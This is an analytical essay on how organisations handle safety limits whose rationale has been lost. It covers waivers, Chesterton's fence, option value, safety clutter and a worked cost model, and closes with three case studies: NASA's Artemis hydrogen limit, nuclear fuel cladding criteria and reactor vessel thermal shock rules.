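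DOE's nearest equivalent is the justification for continued operation. A contractor can request one when it cannot resolve an unreviewed safety question within about a month and has a strong need to keep operating. DOE accepts a simpler analysis than usual, provided it is conservative. The contractor can't use a justification for a planned activity, or after DOE has refused to change the limit.

This restriction would rule out many of the waivers that organisations want most, because launches and product releases are planned activities. By DOE's logic, a team whose planned activity conflicts with a limit should argue openly for a different limit or a formal exemption, rather than seek an emergency permission.

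Suppose that staff at Beaulieu's explosives building find 450 pounds in a cell with a limit of 423, and that moving the excess quickly would be dangerous. A sound waiver would need four things:

- **Scope.** It covers these 450 pounds in this cell. Nobody may add material or start other work there.
- **Expiry.** It ends when staff have moved the excess, or after 30 days if that comes first. DOE asks for a clear termination point, often the completion of a repair, and advises against any justification that runs past 12 months.
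- **Owner.** One named manager has to get the excess moved and close the waiver. DOE's suggested format includes corrective actions but no named person, which seems like an omission, since the contractor as a whole can easily forget.
- **Added protection.** Everyone stays out of the neighbouring cells.

The last item matters most when the rationale is lost. If the design document survives, the manager can point out that 450 pounds is well below 635. Without it, the manager doesn't know how much margin is left, so the added protection shouldn't depend on it. Keeping people out of the neighbouring cells protects them whatever the margin is, but a promise never to exceed 460 pounds protects them only if 460 is safe, which nobody knows.

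### How temporary permission becomes permanent

The standard example is the Space Shuttle. NASA kept a list of critical items, parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and granted waivers for those it could not redesign or replace. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined this system after foam damage led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. The figures usually quoted from its report are 3,233 waivers among 4,222 items in the most serious categories, with more than 36 percent of the waivers unreviewed for ten years. Anyone who reuses these figures should check them against the report.

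If they are right, more than 1,100 waivers had gone at least a decade without review. Part of that total is excusable, because a spacecraft inevitably has some parts that engineers cannot duplicate, such as its wings. A waiver for such a part would never end, so "accepted risk" would have been a more accurate name for it. The lack of review is harder to excuse, because over ten years parts age, suppliers change and flights produce new data, any of which could undermine the original reason for accepting the risk.

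A temporary waiver can become permanent without anyone acting in bad faith. Renewing it usually costs less than fixing the problem, and each uneventful year makes renewal seem safer, even if the hazard is so rare that a year without an incident is little evidence of safety. DOE also treats an approved justification for continued operation as part of the facility's safety basis until the contractor updates the main analysis, so reviewers compare the next proposed change with a baseline that already includes the exception. This is practical for a few months, but if the exception stays for years, people may forget that the original limit was stricter.

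A reviewer can usually recognise a stale waiver from the file and a visit to the site:

- The expiry date has passed, or somebody has extended it more than once without new analysis.
- The waiver ends when a repair is complete, but the repair has no budget or date.
- The owner has left or changed jobs, and nobody has taken over.
- Staff no longer carry out the added protection, or don't know that it was a condition.
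- The latest justification cites only the previous waiver and the absence of accidents.
- The activity has grown beyond the original scope, for example from one batch to every batch.
- Other waivers now affect the same equipment, and nobody has assessed them together.
- Training and procedures present the waived value as the normal limit.

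## Choosing between keeping, relaxing and re-deriving

A waiver only covers one activity temporarily, so someone eventually has to decide what to do with the limit itself. The organisation can keep it and redesign whatever it blocks, relax it, or derive it again. Each option has a decent argument for it, and people often disagree because they guess differently about whether the limit still protects anyone.

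### The case for keeping the limit

Chesterton's fence comes from *The Thing*, a 1929 book by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In the passage, quoted on the forum LessWrong, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain its use.

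Failing to see a reason for a limit is weak evidence that none exists, particularly for someone who arrived long after their predecessors set it. People working under a binding limit also see every week how it hampers their work, but they can't see the accidents it prevents. The utility at Arkansas Nuclear One, for example, knew exactly why its check valves were a nuisance but overlooked the accident they prevented.

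A limit can also protect against hazards that nobody considered when setting it. By 1939, for example, engineers could argue that the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 covered fatigue.

Economists have formalized this caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects that permanently alter a natural area whose worth is not yet known. If better information will arrive later, waiting has a value, called quasi-option value, that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

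OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that could become farmland. Preserving the forest for two periods is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then farming it is worth 140. If the odds are even, committing at the start to preserve it for both periods is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn the forest's value before choosing yields either 320 or 140, which averages 230. Farming the land immediately therefore has to be worth more than 230, rather than the 190 used in the ordinary comparison.

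Applied to safety limits, this argument supports keeping the limit while somebody finds out more. An organisation can usually restore a limit it has relaxed, but it can't undo an accident that happens in the meantime. Money spent on a redesign can't be recovered either, so the argument also counts against redesigning straight away.

OECD notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. A team that leaves a limit alone for ten years without studying it therefore misses the benefit of waiting. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In OECD's example, delaying climate policy saves money that might be wasted but allows more warming. A spacecraft missing its only launch window would be a smaller example.

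Sometimes people can only learn by taking the step they are worried about. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. The chance to learn then strengthens the argument for some development. They think this is less common for environmental harm, which scientists can usually study without developing the site. Safety limits seem similar, because engineers can often cross a limit on a test stand with nobody nearby. They should look for the smallest crossing that would teach them what they need.

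Arrow and Fisher also never claimed that irreversible steps are always wrong. Irreversibility counts against a step, and the benefits can still outweigh it.

### The case for relaxing it

Taken literally, Chesterton's condition would make some limits permanent. If a committee picked the 15-minute lightning wait just because it was a round number, for example, there is no better explanation to find. The condition would also protect the worst-documented limits most, since an organisation could argue only against limits whose full derivation it had.

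On a less strict reading, Chesterton asks the reformer to see the *use* of the fence, which someone can do by looking at what it keeps out today, without knowing who built it. A fence with no use would still fail his test, because there is no use to see.

Safety researchers call rules of this kind safety clutter, which Rae and colleagues defined in 2018 as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. As *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the 2018 study explained that clutter grows because organisations duplicate safety activities, apply rules outside the setting they suit, and specify simple precautions in too much detail. Organisations can easily add a rule, and every accident is an occasion to do so, but they have few occasions to remove one.

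In the talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020), one of the researchers who coined the term, describes a mine where workers had to fill out a card before each job to identify hazards. Managers told him the system worked because everyone filled out the cards. He and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine, and on the third day he did the job even though the machine was still broken.

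Another company required drivers to submit a form with their route and planned breaks. It kept this requirement after installing a system that tracked every vehicle around the clock. When Provan asked why, the staff concluded that they probably no longer needed the form.

Provan argues that useless rules make work more dangerous. When a company extends permits from high-risk jobs to every job, workers get quick at filling them out and stop thinking harder about the few jobs that could kill someone. This is the best argument for relaxing a limit, because it means that both keeping and relaxing a limit can endanger workers. If useless rules only wasted time, an organisation could reasonably keep them just in case.

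The evidence for it is still fairly limited. Raheemy and colleagues held focus groups with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites. They do not claim to have measured whether any activity prevents injuries, and they say a direct causal link between clutter and serious accidents needs more evidence. Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023), in *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, surveyed healthcare staff in the UK and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and routine checks on patients at set intervals as low-value. Their views matter, but they are badly placed to notice the benefit of a rule that prevents one death in twenty years.

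The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a project at the utility Logan Water with Griffith University. The project found that safety documents had little to do with keeping workers safe and that removing clutter improved productivity. But the work was highly repetitive and routine, so crews had plenty of chances to learn the hazards for themselves, which few people have with reactor accidents.

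Limits are also harder to check than forms. A hazard card is supposed to produce a written hazard, so Provan could empty the box and count, but a limit on explosives in a building produces nothing to count when it works. Raheemy and colleagues include an "obsolete" category for practices that outlive the conditions they suited, and some old limits surely belong in it. But they also warn that organisations can cut too much, and that most safety practices have never been rigorously evaluated, which makes the boundary between clutter and protection hard to defend.

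### The case for deriving it again

Re-deriving a threshold means establishing what happens beyond it, rather than why someone chose it. Tests and calculations can often do this even if historical records don't explain the choice, because the hazard, if it exists, can still be studied.

Re-deriving the threshold also addresses most of the good points in the other two arguments. It satisfies the gentler reading of Chesterton, gives the organisation something to learn while it waits, and offers a way to remove a limit that protects nobody. It can also produce a margin, which neither keeping nor relaxing the old number does, and the new value might be stricter than the old one.

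Re-deriving a threshold takes time and money, and the study can be wrong. Engineers can only test for hazards they think of, but the people who set the old limit may have known about a different one. The 1939 proposal to reduce the aircraft safety factor had this weakness, because it considered only the alloys. Searching the archives is therefore useful even if it doesn't turn up the original derivation, because an old memo may mention a hazard that the new derivation should include.

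A study that overlooks a hazard can be worse than no study, because people become less cautious afterwards. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people unwarranted reassurance. The risk of false reassurance seems higher when the team that wants to cross the limit also runs the study.

### Putting numbers on the choice

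A small model makes the trade-offs easier to see. All the numbers are invented and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

Let *p* be the chance that the limit guards against a live hazard, meaning one that could still cause an accident if the organisation relaxed the limit. If the hazard is live, relaxing the limit carries a 0.2 chance of an accident that costs 5,000. The expected cost of relaxing the limit is then *p* × 0.2 × 5,000, or 1,000*p*.

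Keeping the limit means redesigning the system to comply with it, which costs 240 whether or not the hazard is live.

Re-deriving costs 43 for the study and the delay. Suppose first that the study is always right. If it finds a live hazard, the organisation pays another 240 for the redesign. If it finds none, the organisation relaxes the limit at no further cost. The expected total is 43 + 240*p*.

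At *p* = 0.1, relaxing costs 100, keeping costs 240 and re-deriving costs 67. Relaxing and re-deriving break even where 1,000*p* = 43 + 240*p*, which gives *p* = 0.057. Below that, relaxing is cheapest because the hazard is too unlikely to justify the cost of the study. Re-deriving is then cheapest until *p* reaches 0.82. Above that, starting the redesign without the study is cheaper, because the study would very probably recommend it.

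Now suppose the study misses 30% of live hazards. When it misses one, the organisation relaxes the limit and faces the expected accident cost of 1,000. Each live hazard costs 0.7 × 240 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 468 on average, so re-deriving costs 43 + 468*p*. The break-even point between re-deriving and relaxing rises to 0.081, and keeping becomes the cheapest choice once *p* passes 0.42.

| Chance the hazard is live (*p*) | Relax | Keep and redesign | Re-derive, perfect study | Re-derive, study misses 30% |
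|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 240 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 240 | 67 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 240 | 115 | 183 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 240 | 163 | 277 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 240 | 259 | 464 |

Which of the three options in the table is cheapest depends on *p*, which is unknown when the rationale has been lost. A manager who wants to launch can put it at 0.05 and an engineer who objects can put it at 0.1, and neither has a derivation to support their figure. The cheapest option is to relax the limit if *p* is 0.05 and to commission a study if it is 0.1.

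People who disagree about *p* don't always need to settle it. Somebody who thinks *p* is 0.15 and somebody who thinks it is 0.4 should both want the study, even the imperfect one. It makes sense to check whether their estimates fall on opposite sides of a break-even point before spending a month on the disagreement.

False alarms matter too. If the study misses 30% of live hazards and also wrongly flags one in ten limits that guard against nothing, the expected cost becomes 67 + 444*p*. At *p* = 0.1 that is 111, which is more than the 100 for relaxing. A mediocre study can therefore waste money at the same *p* where a good one is clearly worthwhile.

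These figures already include the value of waiting, so adding a further premium for caution to the cost of relaxing would count it twice. At *p* = 0.1, perfect knowledge would reduce the expected cost from 100 to 24, so it is worth 76, and the study provides it for 43. Fisher and Hanemann point out that information isn't worth buying if it costs more than its expected value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the value of keeping an option open cannot exceed the value of information in the overall decision, at least for an all-or-nothing choice.

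The 0.2 is also a guess. It depends on how close the new value is to the level that causes harm, which nobody knows without a derivation. If the chance were 0.05, relaxing would cost 250*p*, less than even the perfect study at every value of *p*. The model also assumes the hazard is either present or absent, but a real re-derivation might support a limit between the old value and the new one.

### What a clean record can show

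The obvious place to look for evidence about *p* is the accident record, which is often clean. Unfortunately a clean record usually says little.

If everyone obeyed the limit, nobody was exposed to conditions beyond it. There would then be no accidents whether the limit prevented them or the hazard never existed, so an accident-free record should not change *p*, the probability that the hazard is real. For the same reason, people who want to keep the limit can't use the record as proof that it works.

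Crossings are more informative, whether they happened under waivers, by mistake or before the limit existed, but it takes many of them to rule out a low failure rate. Suppose people have crossed a limit 24 times without a failure, which is also the number of missions the Space Shuttle had completed before the loss of Challenger. If each crossing has a failure rate *r*, and the crossings are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *r*)^24. This falls to 5% when *r* is 11.7%. The record rules out failure rates above about 12% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A failure rate of 3% would produce a clean record of this length about half the time.

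Doctors use a shortcut to estimate an upper limit on the rate of a complication they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons. With no events in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. For 24 cases it gives 12.5%, which is slightly too high. Quality Digest gives the exact formula for the number of trials needed without a failure, which is the logarithm of one minus the confidence level divided by the logarithm of the reliability. Showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 59 such trials, while a rate of 1% takes 299 and a rate of one in a thousand takes almost 3,000.

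It is a mistake to treat the 12% upper bound as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can be counterproductive in decision calculations. In the cost model, for example, the 0.2 chance of an accident could come from 22 future crossings with a 1% failure rate each. Using 11.7% instead of 1% raises that chance to 94%, and the study then looks worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds about 0.01. An organisation that calculated this way would study nearly every old limit it had.

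*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that comparisons can go wrong if people mix methods. Suppose one procedure has no failures in 24 trials and another has one failure in 20. Someone who uses the 3/*n* rule for the first and the observed rate for the second will compare 12.5% with 5% and choose the second, even though it is the one that has failed.

It is better to use the record to update *p*. Suppose that *p* was 0.1 beforehand and that a live hazard would cause a failure in 1% of crossings. The chance of 24 clean crossings is 79% if the hazard is live and 100% if it isn't, so *p* falls to 0.08. This is about the break-even point for the study that misses 30% of hazards, so even this small change could affect the decision. But someone who started at 0.3 would still be at about 0.25.

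These calculations hold only if past crossings resemble future ones. If the 24 crossings exceeded the limit by 2% and the organisation now wants to exceed it by 20%, they are very little evidence that this is safe. Measurements taken during the crossings may be more useful than the count. If the explosives building has sensors that record strain in its walls, a single test with a known charge could reveal more about the margin than years without an explosion.

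### Who pays

The model adds up costs regardless of who bears them. If the organisation relaxes the limit, it usually saves the 240, but the costs of an accident also fall on crews, neighbours or customers.

Limited liability alone can reverse the answer. Suppose the company would go bankrupt after losing 1,000, leaving other people to bear the remaining 4,000 of an accident's cost. Relaxing the limit then costs the company at most 0.2 × 1,000 × *p*, or 200*p*. Even when *p* is 1, that is less than the cost of either the perfect study or the redesign, so the company would do best to relax the limit even if it knew the limit protected against a live hazard. The company could reach this conclusion with an honest estimate of *p*, which is a good reason to involve a regulator or somebody else who answers for the whole loss.

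Some harms can't be included in the 5,000. An analyst can add a sum for each expected death, as regulators do, but the sum doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to the risk. A test pilot who knows that a limit has no derivation can refuse to fly, but people who live downwind of a plant usually don't know that the limit exists, and an expected saving for the operator gives them no obvious reason to accept the risk.

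## Re-deriving a threshold: three engineering cases

Re-deriving a limit takes six steps:

1. **Name the hazard and the failure mechanism.** "Hydrogen is dangerous" is too vague to test, but engineers can test whether a spark ignites a particular mixture of gases.
2. **Choose the quantity to measure.** It should follow the mechanism closely, and operators need to be able to read it in time to act.
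3. **Test or model the real configuration**, with the right shape, materials, age and surroundings. Testing should continue until something fails, because a series without failures doesn't show where harm begins.
4. **Set a margin** for instrument error, for differences between samples, and for how far the quantity can rise before anyone reacts.
5. **State the validity range** beside the number, and give users some way of noticing when they have left it.
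6. **Get an independent review** from people who did not run the tests and do not need the limit to move.

It also helps to agree beforehand which results would require a stricter limit. Teams often commission such studies because a limit is in their way, so they will be tempted to stop as soon as the results justify a looser one.

### Hydrogen at the Artemis fuelling connection

The Space Launch System, the rocket for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, burns liquid hydrogen. The hydrogen reaches the main tank through a quick-release connection near the rocket's base, and it tends to leak there. In September 2022, NASA called off a launch attempt for Artemis I, the programme's first flight, because of a persistent leak.

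Leaked hydrogen can burn or explode. John Honeycutt, who chairs the Artemis II mission management team, told reporters that hydrogen mixing with air could produce anything from a small flame that cannot sustain itself to "something much worse than that", according to Aerospace America. The measured quantity is the concentration of hydrogen in the cavity around the connection.

For Artemis I the limit was 4%, which NASA had carried over from the Space Shuttle. At ordinary temperatures hydrogen burns in air at concentrations between about 4% and 75% by volume, so below 4% there is too little fuel for a flame to spread. This reason is textbook chemistry and had not been lost, but the threshold was *merely inherited* because NASA had not derived a limit for this cavity.

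NASA purges the cavity with inert gas, so it contains less of the oxygen a flame needs than open air does. If the purge gas is nitrogen, hydrogen will not burn once oxygen makes up less than about 5% of the mixture. Suppose 16% of the gas in the cavity is hydrogen. If the other 84% is ordinary air, the mixture contains about 18% oxygen and burns easily. If the mixture is instead 16% hydrogen, 60% added nitrogen and 24% air, it contains only about 5% oxygen and is at the edge of what can burn. With more nitrogen and less air than that, a spark should not ignite the mixture.

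NASA raised the limit to 16% between the first two missions, based on ignition tests. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson said that an outside test agency had introduced hydrogen to see when it would ignite, and that it would not ignite at 16%. Her account, as Aerospace America reported it, does not give the number of tests or the lowest concentration that ignited.

If the agency tried to ignite the gas ten times at 16% and failed each time, the chance of ignition per attempt could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The margin is one percentage point if the lowest concentration that ignited was 17%, and 14 points if it was 30%. If the agency never tested above 16%, the margin is unknown. The margin also has to allow for the sensor, which may lag behind a rapid rise or miss the place where the gas is most concentrated.

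NASA tested the new limit in February 2026, in a practice countdown with full tanks. AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026) describes how the leak began when engineers increased the pressure to fill the tank faster. It ranged from 12% to 14%, at least three times the old limit. Engineers had learned from Artemis I to manage such a leak by letting the seal warm up and adjusting the pressure, and they filled the tank. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II launch rehearsal hits a snag* (2026) reported that they had to stop pumping hydrogen for a while. When the countdown reached the step that pressurises the tank for launch, the leak quickly rose past 16%, and the countdown stopped with 5 minutes 15 seconds to go.

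So the looser limit still stopped something. NASA completed a second rehearsal on 19 February, according to Starlust's *Artemis II second wet dress rehearsal* (2026).

Journalists were less impressed, and both *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* and National Geographic's *Why it's so hard to fuel the Artemis rockets* asked why the agency was facing the same problem again. A harsher criticism is that NASA accepted the leak instead of fixing it, then changed the limit to allow it. Honeycutt said that NASA had run many tests since Artemis I on how to seal and join the fittings, and that the leak's return surprised the team. He added that the behaviour of a fully assembled 98-metre rocket is hard to reproduce in smaller ground tests.

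The critics have a point even if the ignition tests were sound, because those tests cover only what happens once hydrogen is in the cavity. They don't explain why the seal leaks or how quickly a leak can grow. The 4% limit also happened to stop fuelling while a bad seal was still leaking only slightly. Under the 16% limit, the team can keep fuelling with a seal that is obviously leaking, which leaves less margin when the pressure rises. A separate limit on how fast the reading climbs would restore some of that early warning.

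The 16% limit also applies only inside the cavity while the purge is working. If the purge failed, or if gas escaped into the open air, the 4% limit would apply again. NASA's procedures may well cover these cases, but the press accounts give only the hydrogen figure.

### Fuel cladding in a loss-of-coolant accident

The US limits on fuel cladding, 2,200°F (1204°C) and 17% oxidation, came from the 1973 hearing whose records Hache and Chung searched. Their rationale is unusually well documented but outdated, because it rests on tests of fresh cladding and reactors now keep fuel in use for longer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers No. 13* (2011) noted that criteria of this kind still depended mainly on experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, and that laboratories had used different test methods.

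The hazard is a reactor core that water can no longer cool. In 1967 a government task force concluded that the core must stay in place and essentially intact after an accident, or the fuel would be expected to melt. Armstrong and colleagues describe the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for this goal. The regulation also states the goal separately, as a requirement to keep the core in a coolable shape.

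Hot steam forms a layer of oxide on the surface of the cladding and, beneath it, a layer of metal that has absorbed a lot of oxygen. Both layers are brittle. Only the middle of the wall, called the prior-beta layer, can still bend and carry a load, and it gets thinner the longer the cladding stays in the steam.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a researcher named Hobson ran the ring-crushing tests that led to the 17% threshold. He oxidised tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. He then reassembled the broken pieces to judge whether the metal had bent at all before it broke. The Oak Ridge investigators suggested that cladding should keep some ductility at about 135°C, the temperature at which the pressurised water refilling the reactor boils. In the slow crushing tests, cladding did so only if the load-bearing layer made up at least 58% of the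 oxidised wall.

The temperature limit exists because Hobson's relationship did not hold in hotter steam. Rings that he oxidised at 1315°C were far more brittle than rings oxidised at 1204°C with a similar load-bearing middle layer. Hotter metal can dissolve more oxygen, and the middle layer becomes brittle near room temperature once it contains about 0.7% oxygen by weight, more than it can absorb at 1204°C. The oxidation limit is therefore valid only up to the temperature limit, and anyone who raised the temperature limit would have had to re-derive the oxidation limit.

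The margin was thin in some of the data. In one series of six quench tests, two samples shattered, at calculated oxidations of about 19% and 30%, while another survived 21%. The way the tests were run provided some protection, though nobody in 1973 could have quantified it. Argonne National Laboratory later found that samples kept more ductility when cooled slowly, which is probably closer to a real accident, than when cooled rapidly.

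The commissioners' caution about quench tests on loose samples was justified. In the early 1980s Japanese researchers repeated such tests with the tubes held at both ends, as neighbouring parts of a fuel assembly might hold them. The 17% limit was still adequate for the clamped tubes, but without most of the wide margin found with loose tubes. It remains unclear whether the clamping was realistic or too severe.

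Chung and Garde (1979) reported thermal-shock tests at Argonne and called the limits conservative. By 2001 Chung, writing with Hache, considered the 17% oxidation limit inadequate to keep cladding ductile if it had absorbed more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen by weight. Tests by American and Japanese laboratories showed significant embrittlement at that hydrogen level even when total oxidation was below 17%.

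The hydrogen comes from ordinary operation, when the reactor's water slowly corrodes the cladding and the metal absorbs some of the hydrogen released. During an accident, this hydrogen accelerates the damage that oxygen does. Burnup is the amount of energy a reactor has extracted from its fuel. NRC's *Cladding Embrittlement During Postulated Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* attributes most of the effect of high burnup on embrittlement to absorbed hydrogen. It also found that the cladding's surface finish mattered, but small differences in alloy composition did not. Hobson's rings contained very little hydrogen, so his tests could not have revealed hydrogen's effect.

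In the late 1990s, before it had direct data, the agency dealt with this by subtracting an allowance for normal corrosion from the limit. The NRC's research office later acknowledged that the size of the allowance was a matter of judgement. The subtraction seems a reasonable stopgap, since it made the limit stricter while the tests continued.

Turning the results into a rule has been much slower. The research office recommended new criteria in May 2008. Agency staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule in 2016, and the commissioners returned it in April 2024. They asked staff to take more account of how likely each accident was and to consider whether limits such as the one on cladding temperature belonged in regulation or in guidance.

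The NRC's proposal of July 2026 puts them in guidance. Utilities could volunteer for a new set of rules, 10 CFR 50.46a, which would require them to account for the embrittlement findings. The 2,200°F figure would remain an acceptable upper limit, though some cladding might need a lower one to stay ductile. Utilities that don't volunteer would keep the 1973 limits, even though the NRC writes that these "may not always ensure that the fuel cladding remains ductile". The NRC would continue to check the safety of those plants every year and decide later whether they need new requirements.

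Utilities that volunteer for the stricter criteria would be allowed a looser analysis of the largest and least likely pipe breaks. At present they must show with high probability, which the agency interprets as 95%, that the reactor would stay within the limits after any pipe break. For the largest breaks, the new rules would accept a best estimate with no allowance for uncertainty, which loosens that part of the protection. This may be a good way to get utilities to adopt the stricter criteria, but a utility that has no use for the looser analysis has little reason to volunteer.

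The cladding rules are part of a package of 17 measures, according to Power Magazine. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the package would remove "unnecessary conservatism", a phrase that fits the embrittlement findings poorly. NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), lists 23 November 2026 as the publication date for the final rule, which is earlier than the date in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timetable.

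Researchers have since found a failure mechanism that neither number covers. In a 2006 test at the Halden reactor in Norway, fuel with a burnup of about 92 gigawatt-days per tonne crumbled, and a large quantity escaped through a split in the cladding. More than 40% of the fuel in the specimen was nearly powder. The burnup was well above the US limit of 62, but utilities want to raise that limit. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the separate requirement for a coolable core was meant to guard against unforeseen failures like this one. A re-derivation should likewise keep the general aim in force alongside the new number. The NRC now proposes to accept some escaped fuel if a utility can show that water would still cool it, which would change what the agency has meant by "coolable" since 1973.

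### Thermal shock in reactor vessels

A pressurised water reactor keeps its core in a thick steel vessel. If the water inside suddenly turns cold, the inner surface of the wall cools first, and the hotter steel behind it keeps it from shrinking, which puts the surface under tension. High pressure adds to the stress, and engineers call the combination pressurised thermal shock. New steel can withstand it, but neutrons from the core gradually make the steel brittle, and a small flaw could then grow into a crack through the wall.

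A vessel's reference temperature, which indicates its embrittlement, is roughly where the steel changes from brittle to ductile. Neutrons raise this temperature, so a higher value means a more brittle vessel. The original rule, 10 CFR 50.61, dates from 1985 and sets limits of 270°F (132°C) for plates, forgings and lengthwise welds, and 300°F (149°C) for circumferential welds.

The NRC first derived the limits from an analysis its staff published in 1982 of how likely thermal shock was to crack a vessel, and from its own judgment that a probability of five in a million per year was acceptable. The acceptable probability was a choice, much as the aircraft factor of 1.5 was, but the agency recorded that choice and why the limits depended on it.

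These are also screening limits, so a utility whose vessel will exceed them does not necessarily have to close the plant. It can reduce the number of neutrons that reach the wall, modify the plant, heat the vessel to restore its toughness, or submit a more detailed analysis of that vessel. This is sensible for a limit that depends on uncertain calculations, because crossing it leads to more work instead of an argument about whether to ignore it.

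By the 2000s the limits were about to become binding. NRC's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) explains that no operating vessel would exceed them within its original 40-year licence, but several were getting close and others were likely to exceed them once their licences were extended. The agency had already commissioned a new analysis, which EricksonKirk, Junge and colleagues (2007) summarised in *Technical Basis for Revision of the Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) Screening Limit*.

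The calculation adds up the contributions of all the events that could chill the vessel. In simplified form:

yearly crack frequency = sum over events of (how often the event happens × chance that it cracks the vessel)

The important events include pipe breaks and valves that stick open and later close, which can restore high pressure while the wall is still cold. The chance of a crack depends on the temperature and pressure, how brittle the steel is, and what flaws it has. For example, an event that happened once in 1,000 years and had one chance in 1,000 of cracking the vessel would add one in a million to the total yearly chance of a crack. Engineers can then ask how brittle the steel may become before that total reaches the acceptable value.

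The new analysis had better inputs. Researchers cut samples from the vessels of cancelled plants and examined their flaws, then filled gaps in the data with physical models and expert judgement. Utilities had also been testing samples of vessel steel for years, and the NRC used the results to improve its formula for predicting embrittlement. The analysts modelled three operating plants in detail and compared them with a larger group that had highly embrittled vessels. They found nothing in the design or operation of the larger group that could credibly make the important events worse or more frequent than at the three modelled plants.

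The NRC concluded that the risk was much lower than it had estimated and that the old limits were unnecessarily strict. As with the cladding, the rationale was *outdated*, but here the new evidence pointed towards a looser limit. The alternative rule, 10 CFR 50.61a, took effect in February 2010. eCFR's *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* still included the original limits in July 2026, so a utility can choose between the two rules.

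The alternative rule permits more embrittlement but sets a stricter risk target of one crack per million reactor-years instead of five. For 60 reactors operating for 20 years, that is a 0.12% chance of a crack somewhere in the fleet, compared with 0.6%. Nobody could check either figure from experience, since 1,200 reactor-years without a crack would be the normal result under both, so confidence in the new limits has to come from the inputs to the calculation.

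The rule therefore makes utilities keep checking the inputs. A utility that chooses it must examine its vessel with ultrasound and compare the number and size of the flaws with what the analysis assumed. Even flaws a tenth of an inch deep can contribute to the risk, and nearly all of it comes from flaws within an inch of the inner surface. If inspectors find a larger flaw, the utility has to assess it individually, because a single large flaw could account for a significant part of the allowed risk. The utility also has to check the formula's predictions against samples of its own steel.

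The analysis left out cracks that run from the surface through the vessel's stainless steel lining and well into the metal, because nobody had ever seen any beside the core of a pressurised water reactor. Similar cracks had, however, appeared in 1990 in the vessel head of Quad Cities Unit 2, a different type of reactor. In a pressurised water reactor they would add significantly to the risk, so the NRC requires inspectors to rule them out.

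The rule's text also limits it to plants with construction permits from before February 2010 whose vessels were built to the 1998 edition of the relevant engineering code or an earlier one. The rule excludes new designs such as the AP1000 because the NRC could not show that their vessels would behave like the ones it had studied. Owners of the excluded plants can apply for an exemption with their own analysis.

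The NRC published a proposal in October 2007, received comments, and changed the text enough that it asked for comments again in August 2008. Some of the changes helped utilities, which may now correct for known errors in ultrasonic measurements. The NRC must approve the correction method, which is wise because utilities could use corrections to make flaws look smaller.

### What made each revision possible

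| Limit | State of the rationale | New evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen at the fuelling connection | Merely inherited | Ignition tests | Looser, from 4% to 16% |
| Cladding temperature and oxidation | Outdated | Tests on high-burnup and hydrogen-rich cladding | Stricter for cladding with absorbed hydrogen, but voluntary and still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Vessel embrittlement | Outdated | Flaws in real vessels, steel samples, better models | Looser, with compulsory inspections |

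In each case, somebody had obtained physical evidence that the people who set the original limit did not have. More computing or more careful argument about the old data would probably not have been enough, at least in the hydrogen and cladding cases. It makes sense for an organisation planning a re-derivation to ask early what it could now test that its predecessors couldn't.

The looser limits took effect sooner than the stricter one. EricksonKirk and colleagues finished their manuscript in May 2006, and the thermal shock rule took effect less than four years later. NASA relaxed its hydrogen limit between two missions. The stricter cladding criteria had still not taken effect by May 2026, after 18 years. The earlier cost model relied on the assumption that an organisation acts promptly when a study finds an existing hazard, which was too optimistic for the cladding case.

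Part of the delay has innocent explanations. Changing the cladding limits affects nearly every US reactor, the NRC checks each year that plants remain safe, and the discovery of crumbling fuel complicated the subject. Three hand-picked cases also can't establish a general rule. Still, the operators had a direct interest in both looser limits, and reactor operators gain little from a stricter one. A team re-deriving a threshold should decide at the outset who will push through an unwelcome result.

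None of these three rationales was completely lost. Engineers still knew which hazard each limit was for, so they could go straight to measuring it. When a rationale is truly lost, engineers first have to identify the hazard, and that is the hard step. If NASA's staff had forgotten that the 4% limit was meant to prevent ignition, they might have taken it for a limit on wasted fuel and tested the wrong thing.

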